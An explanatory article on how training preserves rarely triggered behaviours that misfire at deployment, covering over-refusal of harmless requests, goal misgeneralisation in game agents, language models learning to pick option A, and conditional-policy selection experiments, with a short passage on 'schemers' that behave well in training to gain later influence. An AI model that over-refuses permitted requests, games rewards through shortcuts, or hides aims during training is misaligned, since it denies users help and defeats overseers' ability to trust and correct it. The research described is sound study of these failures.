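# Rarely active AI behaviours that help in training and misfire at deployment

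## How training keeps a behaviour that is seldom active

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, have some rarely active behaviours, which appear on only a small share of prompts. Refusal is one example. Developers train a model to decline requests for help with a burglary or a poisoning, but to answer nearly everything else. Training keeps a rarely active behaviour if it raises the model's score on the training prompts where it appears. Those prompts may be few, and they may differ a good deal from the ones people send once the model is in use, so a behaviour that raises the score in training can still do badly afterwards.

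The range of prompts and tasks on which developers train a model, with the frequency of each kind, is the training distribution. Deployment is the model's use after training, on prompts that its developers did not choose. A behaviour's trigger is the feature of a situation that in fact sets the behaviour off, and this may differ from the feature its developers had in mind. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give a pair of requests that makes the difference plain. A burglar asks how to break open a locked filing cabinet and steal papers from an office. An office worker asks how to get papers out of a filing cabinet legally and securely. The developers want harm to set off the refusal. If the model has learned to react to talk of cabinets and of taking documents from offices, then that talk is the trigger, and the office worker gets a refusal too. (Xue and colleagues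 keep the phrase "refusal trigger" for harmless cues of this sort. The wider sense, any feature that sets a behaviour off, also suits behaviours other than refusal.)

The office worker's refusal is a misfire, meaning that the behaviour appears where it does harm or is of no use. Researchers call this particular misfire over-refusal. A failure to fire is the opposite error, as when the burglar words the request blandly enough that the model helps. Spread occurs when developers reward a behaviour under one condition and it also becomes more common outside that condition. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that refusal spread in this way during training. While a small model was learning to refuse toxic prompts, its probability of refusing an entirely normal one rose to about 10 per cent in the early and middle phases. The paper's explanation is that a training step on one prompt also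 shifts the model's answers to other prompts, and the shift is larger when the two prompts are more alike to the model. By this measure, prompts that only seem toxic stayed very close to toxic ones throughout training.

### What the two kinds of training do

Developers mostly instil refusal, according to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), by supervised fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate example answers. For refusal, the examples pair harmful requests with polite refusals, and developers usually mix in harmless requests with helpful answers so that the model does not start to refuse everything. Xue and colleagues write the quantity that training tries to make small as a weighted sum:

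total loss = α × (loss on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests paired with answers)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the harmless requests drop out of the sum, and a model that refused every prompt would fit the remaining data perfectly. A lower α penalises needless refusals, but only on the harmless requests in the data. If those are all recipes and essay questions, they put little direct pressure on how the model responds to requests about filing cabinets.

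In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts this with fine-tuning, which adjusts the model towards a given text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. RL from human feedback uses a score for the whole response, and it also teaches the model which responses to avoid.

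In a common form of RL, the model makes several attempts at the same prompt. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of RL training, explains that each attempt receives an "advantage", which is positive if the attempt beat the group's average score and negative if it fell short. The update makes tokens in the better attempts more likely and tokens in the worse ones less likely, with a cap on the size of a single step. This is a policy-gradient method, and *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes all such methods similarly, as making actions with above-average expected reward more likely and the rest less likely.

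Suppose a model responds to a harmful request eight times, refusing three times and complying five times, and each refusal scores 1 while each compliant answer scores 0. The average score is 0.375, so each refusal is 0.625 above average and each compliant answer is 0.375 below it. Training therefore makes refusal more likely on this prompt and, to some extent, on similar prompts. If the model had refused all eight times, it would have learned nothing from them, because *What Broke & Why* points out that a model learns nothing from a group of responses with identical scores.

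When a harmless request looks harmful, the model may refuse it in all eight attempts. All eight then score 0, and RL of this form doesn't correct the mistake, even though the training set includes the prompt that exposes it. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because the developers supply the right answer, so the model doesn't have to find it by chance.

### Rules that score the same

Both kinds of training affect the rule behind a model's answers only through the answers themselves. Two rules that give the same answer to every training prompt therefore earn the same score, however long training on those prompts continues.

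Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show this with a toy task in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task and work equally well on new pictures with the same arrangement: go by shape, go by size (the moons were smaller, so counting white pixels works), or go by position. A person would go by shape, but the network went by position, and when the researchers moved the shapes around, it dropped to random guessing. Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut: it does well on new data from the same source as the training data and fails on data that differ from it systematically. One of their real cases is a system that detected pneumonia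 in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

When such rules score equally well in training, the network's design or chance can determine which one it learns. Geirhos and colleagues note that in the star-and-moon task, a convolutional network, which handles all parts of an image alike, could not have learned the shortcut of relying on position. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They took production-grade procedures in computer vision, medical imaging,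 language processing and the prediction of outcomes from health records, varied arbitrary choices such as the random seed (the number that fixes the starting values and the order of the data), and ran stress tests on the resulting predictors. Among predictors that did equally well on ordinary tests, some did better than others on the stress tests.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the training data favour the wrong rule. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink predicted cancer in the training images, so a rule that ignored it would have scored worse. Refusal can fail in either way. If the training set contains no harmless requests that look harmful, "refuse what is harmful" and "refuse what looks harmful" score equally well, and the training procedure is underspecified.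 If the people or programs scoring the responses also judge requests by appearance, they give the intended rule a lower score, and the failure is structural.

Both papers date from 2020 and deal mainly with systems that classify or predict. They show how a model can learn the worse of two rules that fit its training data equally well, but not how often this happens in chat models. *Refuse without Refusal* gives some reason to think it happens with refusal. It traces false refusals to superficial features of wording and finds that the stock refusal phrases in the training answers contribute to the problem. A rarely active behaviour is also harder to test than the rule in the stars and moons example. That network had to apply its rule to every picture, but a refusal rule shows on only a few prompts in a hundred, so an ordinary test reveals very little about it.

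### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 training prompts, 20 are harmful. All 20 look harmful, and so does 1 of the harmless prompts. The other 979 look harmless. An answer counts as right if the model refuses a harmful prompt or helps with a harmless one.

Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 prompts, 20 of which are harmful. If it refuses whatever looks harmful, it handles 999 correctly, compared with 980 if it never refuses, so training will keep the refusing rule. Suppose the model is then deployed on 1,000 prompts, of which 5 are harmful and 100 are harmless but look harmful, such as questions about killing a computer process or the plot of a crime novel. The same rule now gets 900 right, while never refusing would get 995.

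| Rule | Right in training | Right at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse whatever looks harmful | 999 | 900 |
| Never refuse | 980 | 995 |
| Refuse only what is harmful | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The rule is the same in both columns, but 20 of its 21 refusals were correct in training and only 5 of 105 are correct at deployment. A held-out test of another 1,000 prompts from the training distribution would not have warned the developers, because the rule would again get about 99.9 per cent of them right. The example also overstates the rule's accuracy by assuming that every harmful prompt looks harmful. If 2 of the 5 harmful prompts at deployment were innocently worded, the rule would miss them and its number of correct responses would fall to 898.

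Training may go on to produce the rule in the bottom row of the table, which gets everything right, but the incentive is slight. A model that switches from never refusing to refusing whatever looks harmful gets 19 more answers right per 1,000. Switching from there to the exact rule adds only 1 more, and the exact rule is presumably harder to learn, because the model has to work out what a request is for and cannot rely on how it sounds.

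The general condition needs little notation. Let T be the set of prompts that contain the trigger, and let Δ(x) be the score the model gains on prompt x by showing the behaviour, compared with not showing it. Where the trigger is absent the behaviour is silent and Δ is zero. Averaged over all prompts, the behaviour is then worth

G = P(T) × E[Δ(x) | x in T]

or, in words, the share of prompts with the trigger times the average gain on those prompts. Training favours the behaviour when G is positive on the training distribution. The behaviour does net harm in use when G is negative on the deployment distribution. Nothing prevents both from being true at once, because the two distributions may give the trigger a different frequency and fill T with different prompts. In the example the training value is 0.021 × 19/21, or 0.019. The deployment value is 0.105 × (−95/105), or −0.095.

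The comparison so far treats all errors as equally bad, which is plainly wrong for refusal. Let b be the harm avoided by refusing one harmful request and c the harm done by refusing one harmless request. On the deployment prompts, refusing whatever looks harmful means refusing 5 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, so it beats never refusing if 5b > 100c, that is, if b > 20c. A developer who thinks that helping one poisoner is worse than thirty needless refusals should still prefer the crude rule to no refusals, even though it gets 95 fewer answers right. The count of right answers shows that the behaviour's record has reversed, but whether the behaviour is bad on balance depends on how bad each kind of error is.

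### How strong the pressure is

Training strengthens or weakens a behaviour more when its trigger occurs more often and when the behaviour then gains or loses more reward. In RL, the effect also depends on how often the model produces the behaviour, since RL can only score what the model does.

*Physics of RL*, an essay that proposes a toy model of these dynamics, sorts a model's attempts into those that show a given pattern and those that do not. Write p for the probability of showing it, r₁ for the average reward when the pattern appears and r₀ for the average reward when it does not. The overall reward is p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀. If training adjusts p through an S-shaped (logistic) function of some underlying number, as the essay assumes, the push on that number is proportional to

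p × (1 − p) × (r₁ − r₀)

and, where only a share q of the training prompts contains the trigger, the whole expression is multiplied by q. A refusal that the model produces once in a hundred attempts gets a push of 0.0099 times the reward gap. One that it produces half the time gets 0.25 times the gap, about 25 times as much. The push also fades as p approaches 1, which agrees with the case of the eight identical refusals that taught nothing. The essay's author warns against taking the details of the model too seriously, and no one should read these figures as measurements of a real training run.

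*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports a similar result for REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy-gradient methods, in which likely tokens receive proportionally larger updates and unlikely tokens much weaker ones. Imitation, by contrast, tends to raise the probability of less likely outputs too. The order of the training stages therefore matters. Fine-tuning on examples can introduce a refusal that RL alone would seldom have found, and RL can then strengthen it.

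### Habits and aims

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that reward strengthens habits tied to particular situations, and that a trained model need not come to want reward itself. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen discusses Turner's example of an AI that puts rubbish away. Some circuit in the network makes the AI reach for rubbish when rubbish is in view, and reward for tidying gives that circuit more influence, even if the AI never thinks about reward. Mallen concludes more generally that training selects whatever internal patterns produce the rewarded behaviour. A pattern that is active in only a few contexts has to produce rewarded behaviour only in those contexts, so many different patterns could be selected, including rote habits with no aim behind them.

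A reply in the discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* disputes Turner's conclusion, objecting that even a simple RL algorithm may produce a model that has learned to run an internal procedure for maximising reward. *Physics of RL* adds that explicit reasoning about reward has already emerged in some models. The dispute makes no difference to the 20 harmful training prompts, because a habit of refusing and a desire for high marks yield the same 20 refusals. But in a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen stresses that the same behaviour in training can lead to very different behaviour in deployment, depending on what drove it.

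It is also unclear how many narrow habits a model will carry. Mallen gives a reason to expect few. Each time training introduces a new kind of task, a model with only task-specific habits has none that fits, so the updates favour patterns that work across tasks. The simulations in *Physics of RL* support this. When the training tasks are varied enough, a general pattern comes to dominate, provided that it helps and that learning it on one task carries over to others. But Mallen also notes that developers may use only a handful of kinds of reward, in which case one habit for each would work nearly as well. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows that RL can at least select among conditional rules of this kind. In models built to mix several such rules, RL selected the one that earned the most reward on the training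 tasks, regardless of what it did elsewhere.

### Other ways through training

A behaviour can appear at deployment without having been rewarded in training. Sometimes it never occurred in training, so scores could neither reinforce nor discourage it. Mallen suspects that many current models finish RL without learning certain kinds of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. An unwanted behaviour can likewise go unpenalised because the model never tried it in training.

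A behaviour can also persist because it appears in training but doesn't affect the score. If a turn of phrase is as common in good attempts as in bad ones, training doesn't consistently make it more or less likely. *What Broke & Why* mentions that many RL set-ups penalise a model for drifting too far from the starting model, and this penalty tends to preserve the phrase.

The remaining possibility is that the model hides the behaviour on purpose. Mallen calls a model a "schemer" if it performs well in training to gain influence after deployment, which it wants for some further goal of its own. One weakness of this strategy is that the model would have to recognise reliably when it is in training. Mallen sees another, which is that the model's other aims may weaken from disuse if all it ever has to do in training is score well.

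## Game agents that keep collecting what they no longer need

Small video games are useful for studying behaviours that outlast their usefulness, because researchers control everything an agent meets in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), researchers at the AI company DeepMind trained agents to play a game on a grid. The agent earns a point for each apple it collects and loses a point when a monster attacks it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points. If a monster attacks an agent that has a shield, the attack destroys both the monster and the shield.

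The best strategy changes during an episode (one round of the game). Shields are worth collecting only while monsters remain. Once the last monster is gone, the agent should spend its remaining steps collecting apples.

The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all for 200 steps. Monsters nearly always remain at the end of a 25-step episode, so agents trained on these episodes had rarely encountered a situation where shields were useless. In the 200-step test, they kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on longer episodes turned more towards the apples.

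"Collect shields" and "collect shields while there are monsters" prescribe the same moves as long as monsters remain, so short episodes don't reward one rule over the other. Suppose, for illustration, that the last monster is usually destroyed at step 50. A 25-step episode then contains no monster-free steps, a 100-step episode contains 50 and a 200-step episode contains 150. An agent trained on 200-step episodes spends three quarters of its training without monsters, where the rules differ and every unneeded shield takes time it could spend collecting apples.

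Shield collecting isn't rare in this game, and in a short episode it is much of what the agent does. Like refusal, it is right only under a certain condition. The developers wanted the agent to collect shields when monsters are present, but it seems to have learned to respond to the shield itself. The researchers varied the length of the training episodes and gave every agent the same test, so the role of training is well established here. They also designed the example to produce the failure, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

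This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) define it as a case where a system's capabilities carry over to a new situation but its goal does not. The shield collector, for example, still navigates the grid well. The paper distinguishes this from specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a poor choice of reward. The shield collecting was not specification gaming, because the monster game's scoring was sound and agents earned no points for picking up shields.

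### A needless question

The same researchers produced a similar failure in a language model, DeepMind's Gopher, without training it. They gave it a prompt containing ten example dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then works out a sum such as x + y − 3. Gopher then had to handle new sums in the same way.

Gopher asked the right questions when a sum had one unknown or three. When a sum had none, it still asked at least one question before answering, such as what the value of 6 was. All ten examples fitted both "ask about what you don't know" and "ask something, then answer", so only a sum with no unknowns could show which rule Gopher was following.

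Gopher picked up this habit from the examples in its prompt, without any reward or change to its parameters. A companion post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, uses the case to argue that the problem can arise in any learning system, not only under RL. The case is therefore good evidence that ambiguous examples can teach an unwanted habit, but it doesn't show what reward does to a behaviour over many rounds of training.

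### Coins and keys

The best-known case of goal misgeneralisation, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), works differently. The agent played CoinRun, a game in which it starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. In training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. To test what the agent was aiming for, they also made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so it was apparently aiming to go right rather than to reach the wall.

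This mistaken aim is active from the first step of every episode, in both training and testing, and a single level with the coin in the wrong place exposes it. The shield collector, by contrast, plays correctly as long as there are monsters, so an observer who stopped watching at step 25 would see no mistake.

Keys and Chests, another of Langosco and colleagues' games, is more like the shields example. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test reversed the ratio, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it also tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

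Langosco and colleagues tested, on a small grid, whether such agents are pursuing a goal or just making an ordinary error. They compared how probable an agent's path is if it is heading for some goal with how probable it is if the agent is following a fixed set of reactions. The probability that the path was goal-directed was 0.9999 for an agent that went to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. It also doesn't show whether the network contains anything that deserves to be called a desire, so the disagreement over whether these agents have aims or only habits remains open.

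When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested smaller shares and a different way of choosing training levels. A second program, the adversary, picked levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. An agent with the wrong aim does worst on levels where that aim and the right one call for different actions, so in most of the experiments the adversary picked these levels far more often than chance would. In a maze game with a piece of cheese, all the regret-based methods produced agents with the right aim when only 1 per cent of the underlying levels separated the two aims. Ordinary random sampling failed at shares where these methods still worked. But the adversary can only pick levels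 that separate the aims if they exist, and the 25-step monster game has almost none.

### Predicting an agent's choices from its training

In all these games the researchers found out what the agent was after by watching it go wrong. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict it from the agent's training history. Their agents moved through small mazes towards an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on one goal each, then gave copies of each agent a second stage of training on one of 8 goals. That makes 12 + 96 = 108 training histories, which the researchers call pipelines. (They later added pipelines with a distractor, an extra object that earned nothing, for a total of 298 agents.)

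The test placed two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. There were 276 possible pairs of the 24 objects, some of which had colours and shapes that no agent had seen as a goal. Training without distractors does not determine what an agent should do with two objects, so it might have wandered at random.

Brown and Young used three quarters of the object pairs to give each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. On average across all the agents, and leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. So the agents had fairly consistent preferences, even in situations that their training had left open.

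Shape usually mattered more than colour, although this depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds.

The prediction method, latent policy gradients, replaces the 4.8 million parameters of an agent's network with ten adjustable numbers. It uses these to calculate a value for each of ten features (four colours and six shapes). An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and the agent is more likely to go to an object with a higher value. To make a prediction, the method simulates the agent's training history stage by stage, starting each stage with the values from the end of the previous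 one. At each stage it raises the goal object's value towards a fixed level, mostly by raising the value of whichever of the object's two features this sort of network learns more readily. The values of other features may also rise or fall slightly, because the network only partly distinguishes them from the goal's features.

Brown and Young fitted 57 settings that control how the values change and are shared by all the agents. The table shows three histories calculated with the fitted settings, assuming that all values start at zero and that every stage runs until the goal object is worth exactly 1.

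| Training goals | Value of red | Value of cross shape | Value of diamond shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

In the first two rows, the cross outweighs red and red outweighs the diamond, which matches what the agents did. In the bottom row, the agent begins its second stage already valuing red, so a red cross is worth 0.56 − 0.14 = 0.42 from the start. Training can add only 0.58 more, and a third of that goes to red. An agent that already earns its reward by going for red has little reason to learn about crosses, so the cross ends up with much less value than in the top row, while the diamond keeps nearly all of its own. Brown and Young observed the same thing in their mazes. When two successive goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more, and the new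 feature gained much less than it would have otherwise.

The method was tested on held-out pipelines, a quarter of them at a time. Error was measured as KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted frequencies of the outcomes match the observed ones exactly. The method's error was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for a guess that treated all three outcomes (one object, the other, or neither) as equally likely, and 0.207 for a version that ignored everything before the last stage of training. The method also beat uniform guessing on a harder test, predicting two-stage pipelines from one-stage ones alone, with an error of 0.185 compared with 0.378.

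These predictions are good but imprecise. Fitting scores directly to each agent's own choices lowers the error on the full data to 0.092, but that is only possible after watching the agent. A version that treated both stages as simultaneous did almost as well, with an error of 0.155, so the order of the stages mattered less than the discussion of early preferences might suggest.

### How far this carries over to language models

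These particular preferences probably don't carry over even to other game agents. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this result, then reversed the preference by changing only the random seed. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, though they argue that the large number of similar pipelines partly makes up for this. They tested one kind of network and one training algorithm, and they attribute the influence of shape to the network's design.

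Language models have already learned a great deal from text when RL starts, whereas the maze agents started from random parameters. Brown and Young could also list every feature that their agents might respond to. The method needs such a list because it assigns values to the features, and nobody has one for the prompts that people send to a chatbot. Toy agents can still offer a clean test of cause and effect, because researchers can train hundreds of them and change one thing at a time.

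Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, tested whether the same cause works in language models, using an experiment that closely resembles CoinRun. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and trained ten small and medium-sized models on them by RL, with the right answer always at option A. Every reward was correct, but a model could earn it by doing the maths or by choosing A. On test questions with the options shuffled, Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, fell from 82 to 31 per cent accuracy and chose A 94 per cent of the time. Alibaba's larger Qwen2.5 models stayed accurate under the same training. Mishra and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't determine which models pick up the shortcut, and that developers have to test for it.

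Some of the affected models still reached the right number in their written reasoning, then chose A anyway. The game agents similarly kept their skills but misapplied them. The shortcut also appeared outside maths. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent after training with shuffled answers. Mishra and colleagues then gave the affected models 200 more training steps with the options shuffled. Several recovered on the maths questions, but two of the three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84 per cent of the non-maths questions.

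## Language models that follow different rules on different tasks

The models that learned to choose option A used this shortcut on every kind of question. A language model can also learn a conditional policy, a rule for behaving differently on different kinds of prompt, such as answering questions about code and refusing questions about medicine. If the training prompts are all about code, the model never loses reward for refusing medical questions.

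Barzdukas and colleagues built a model that mixed two conditional policies and observed which one RL favoured. They used Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, and multiple-choice questions from ARC-Easy, a standard test. Each question had one of two labels above it, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The labels did not affect the correct answer, and the same questions appeared under both.

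The researchers named the two policies Alice and Bob. The Alice policy is to answer correctly under label A and refuse under label B, and the Bob policy is the reverse. To teach the model both, they took 375 questions and wrote four example responses to each, one for every combination of policy and label. Fine-tuning on these 1,500 transcripts produced a model that followed each policy about half the time. Every example response opened with the policy's name, so the model's own responses did too, and the researchers could see which policy it was following.

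The researchers then ran RL on 480 prompts, all with label A. They rewarded only correct answers, regardless of which name the model gave. By the end, the model almost always called itself Alice, under both labels. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, averaged over five runs, while accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 0.40 to 0. When the researchers trained on label B instead, the model came to call itself Bob, and its accuracy under label A fell to zero.

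Under label A, the model still answered the same science questions about as well as the original Gemma, which scored 65.1 per cent, so it hadn't forgotten the science. RL included no prompts with label B, so it didn't reward the refusals under that label. Their increase is a clear case of spread, because RL rewarded choosing Alice under label A and the model chose between Alice and Bob in much the same way under both labels.

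If the model went from following Alice half the time to following her always, its accuracy under label A should have doubled, but it rose only from 0.40 to 0.63. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the sampling temperature, which sets how random the choice of each token is. They had measured accuracy at temperature 0, where the model always produces the most likely token. A model that leans only slightly towards Alice on a question then answers as Alice every time, so small imbalances in the starting mixture can have a large effect on measured accuracy. In preliminary runs at temperature 1, accuracy doubled as expected, from 0.30 to 0.60.

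### How reward moves the weights

Barzdukas and colleagues describe the fine-tuned model as a weighted mixture of N policies. The probability that it gives response y to prompt x is

P(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x) + … + w_Nπ_N(y | x)

where πᵢ(y | x) is the probability of that response under policy i, and the weights w add up to 1. Each weight depends on an adjustable number called a logit, written η:

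wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / (exp(η₁) + … + exp(η_N))

Raising one policy's logit increases its weight at the expense of the others. In this idealised picture the policies themselves stay fixed, and RL changes only the logits. If it follows the slope of the expected reward, then

rate of change of ηᵢ = wᵢ × (rᵢ − R̄)

where rᵢ is the average reward that policy i earns on the training prompts and R̄ is the average for the whole mixture. The researchers call the resulting shift in weights policy selection.

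Suppose Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5. On prompts labelled A, Alice earns 0.6 on average and Bob earns 0, so the mixture earns 0.3. Alice's logit rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate, so the gap between their logits grows at 0.30 per unit of training time.

Policies that differ only in a rare behaviour separate far more slowly. Suppose two equally weighted policies respond identically except on 2 per cent of prompts, the share of harmful requests in the 1,000-prompt example, where one earns a point more. Their average rewards then differ by 0.02, and the gap between their logits grows at a rate of 0.01, a thirtieth of the rate for Alice and Bob. If the two policies never differ on a training prompt, the rate is zero, however differently they behave elsewhere.

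For two policies, the formula simplifies to 2w₁w₂(r₁ − r₂), so training only slowly strengthens a policy that the model rarely follows, as in the toy model from *Physics of RL*.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove two results about this process, assuming that the policies don't all earn the same reward and that training changes the logits continuously:

- **Concentration.** The weight of every policy that earns less than the highest average reward tends to zero.
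- **Amplification.** If two policies tie for the highest reward and one starts with more weight, the ratio of its weight to the other's keeps growing.

Amplification can widen the gap between two policies even if they never differ in training. For example, a mixture might contain three policies with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, where the first two always earn 1 and the third always earns 0. The mixture earns 0.8, so the logits change at rates of 0.10, 0.06 and −0.16. The gap between the first two logits grows at a rate of 0.04 because both policies gain as the third declines, but the one with more weight gets the larger update. Training could likewise strengthen a model's existing tendency to refuse whatever looks harmful, even if the intended rule scores just as well.

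This drift comes from the form of the update, not from a difference in reward. Tied policies keep the same ratio throughout under natural gradient ascent, a variant that corrects for how strongly each logit affects the model's outputs. Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether one of the tied policies eventually takes over completely under the ordinary update.

### More labels, and labels with dates

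A larger version of the experiment used six labels, A to F, and 20 policies, one for each possible choice of three labels. Each policy answered under its three labels and refused under the others. After fine-tuning on 13,506 transcripts, no single policy dominated. The researchers then ran RL on 4,800 prompts with labels A, D and F. Only one policy, ADF, answered under all three, and the model came to follow it almost exclusively. Accuracy rose to roughly 60 per cent under the three trained labels and fell to zero under B, C and E.

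The formula shows roughly how much harder this selection is. If a policy gets 60 per cent right wherever it answers, ADF earns 0.6 on the training prompts. The nine policies that share two of its labels earn 0.4, the nine that share one earn 0.2, and BCE earns nothing. With equal weights of 0.05, the gap between ADF and the next-best policies grows at 0.05 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.01, again a thirtieth of the rate for Alice and Bob. RL still found ADF, with a larger training budget. Had the prompts carried only labels A and D, four policies would have tied for first place (ABD, ACD, ADE and ADF), and reward could not have determined the third label under which the model would answer. Barzdukas and colleagues don't report such a run.

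Another version tested a common remedy for outdated training: continually retraining a model on recent tasks from its actual use. The labels were now years from 2024 to 2027. Each of three policies answered questions up to its own cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. The policies made up 80, 15 and 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data, respectively, so the model at first refused most questions dated after 2024.

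| Stage | Most common policy | Its share | Accuracy on 2027 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | Cutoff 2024 | 78% | 0 |
| After RL on 2025 questions | Cutoff 2025 | 81% | 0 |
| After further RL on 2026 questions | Cutoff 2026 | 96% | 0 |

Each round of RL fixed the answers to questions from the year it covered but, as expected, did not improve those for 2027. None of the three policies answers questions from 2027, so selecting among them could not raise the score. The middle row is more informative. On questions from 2025, the policies with cutoffs in 2025 and 2026 earn the same reward, though the later cutoff would have worked better afterwards. The fine-tuning data favoured the 2025 cutoff by three to one, and after RL its lead was at least four to one. Amplification would produce this pattern, although measuring at temperature 0 can also exaggerate a lead.

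Barzdukas and colleagues designed both versions with a schemer in mind, a model that behaves well in training to serve hidden aims. Further training might only teach a schemer to recognise training tasks more accurately, without changing its aims. The small models in the experiments have no hidden aims, so they reproduce only a schemer's outward behaviour. The researchers suggest that developers should remove clues to the date from task prompts if failures over time prove likely.

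### Variations on Alice and Bob

The researchers repeated the two-policy experiment with other models and with several variations of the task. In one variation, the unhelpful policy always chose the letter after the correct one instead of refusing. In another, they dropped the labels and used two tests, so that Alice answered ARC-Easy science questions and Bob answered RACE-Middle reading-comprehension questions. They also replaced the names with languages, so that one policy reasoned in English and answered under label A, and the other reasoned in Chinese and answered under label B.

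| Version | Accuracy on the trained kind of prompt | Accuracy on the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, original set-up | 40% → 63% | 40% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38% → 79% | 39% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31% → 65% | 35% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46% → 92% | 44% → 0% |
| Wrong letter in place of refusal | 40% → 65% | 40% → 15% |
| Two different tests, no labels | 17% → 34% | 37% → 0% |
| Reasoning language in place of names | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

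The result with the 27B model makes it unlikely that the effect occurs only in very small models. The version without labels shows that the model can use a question's content, rather than an artificial tag, to determine which behaviour a policy prescribes. In the version with wrong letters, some accuracy remained because the model couldn't follow the policy perfectly, since it has to identify the right answer to give the one after it.

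The language version comes closest to something that might happen by accident. RL covered only label B and rewarded only the final answer, yet the share of label A responses with Chinese reasoning rose from 40 to 95 per cent. As a result, the model mostly refused label A questions, even though 55 per cent of its answers to them had been right before. This version was also the hardest to build, and the researchers had to revise how they produced the Chinese reasoning before fine-tuning gave a stable mixture.

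### When training includes both kinds of task

Barzdukas and colleagues report no run in which RL used both labels. Their formula predicts that with an even split, Alice and Bob would each earn 0.3, neither logit would move, and the model would keep refusing half the questions. But the formula gives each policy a single weight for all prompts, whereas a neural network could learn to follow Alice under label A and Bob under label B, and so answer every question.

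In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B to do arithmetic in two ways. Some problems gave a starting value and a list of operations to carry out. Others gave the result and asked for the starting value. The model could reason forwards through the operations, which suits the first type, or backwards from the end, which suits the second. A coin toss decided which method each training solution used, so the fine-tuned model also picked a method at random. It got about 80 per cent of the problems right.

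RL on a mixture of harder problems then raised accuracy to at least 95 per cent on both types in all three runs. Most of the improvement came from matching the method to the problem. Models that had learned only one method got stuck at about 60 per cent (forwards) or 50 per cent (backwards), because RL had no second method to select. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues made 90 per cent of the RL problems the forward type, the model still reached near-perfect accuracy and reasoned forwards on about 90 per cent of the problems, so reward for the common type did not drive out the method that the rare type needed.

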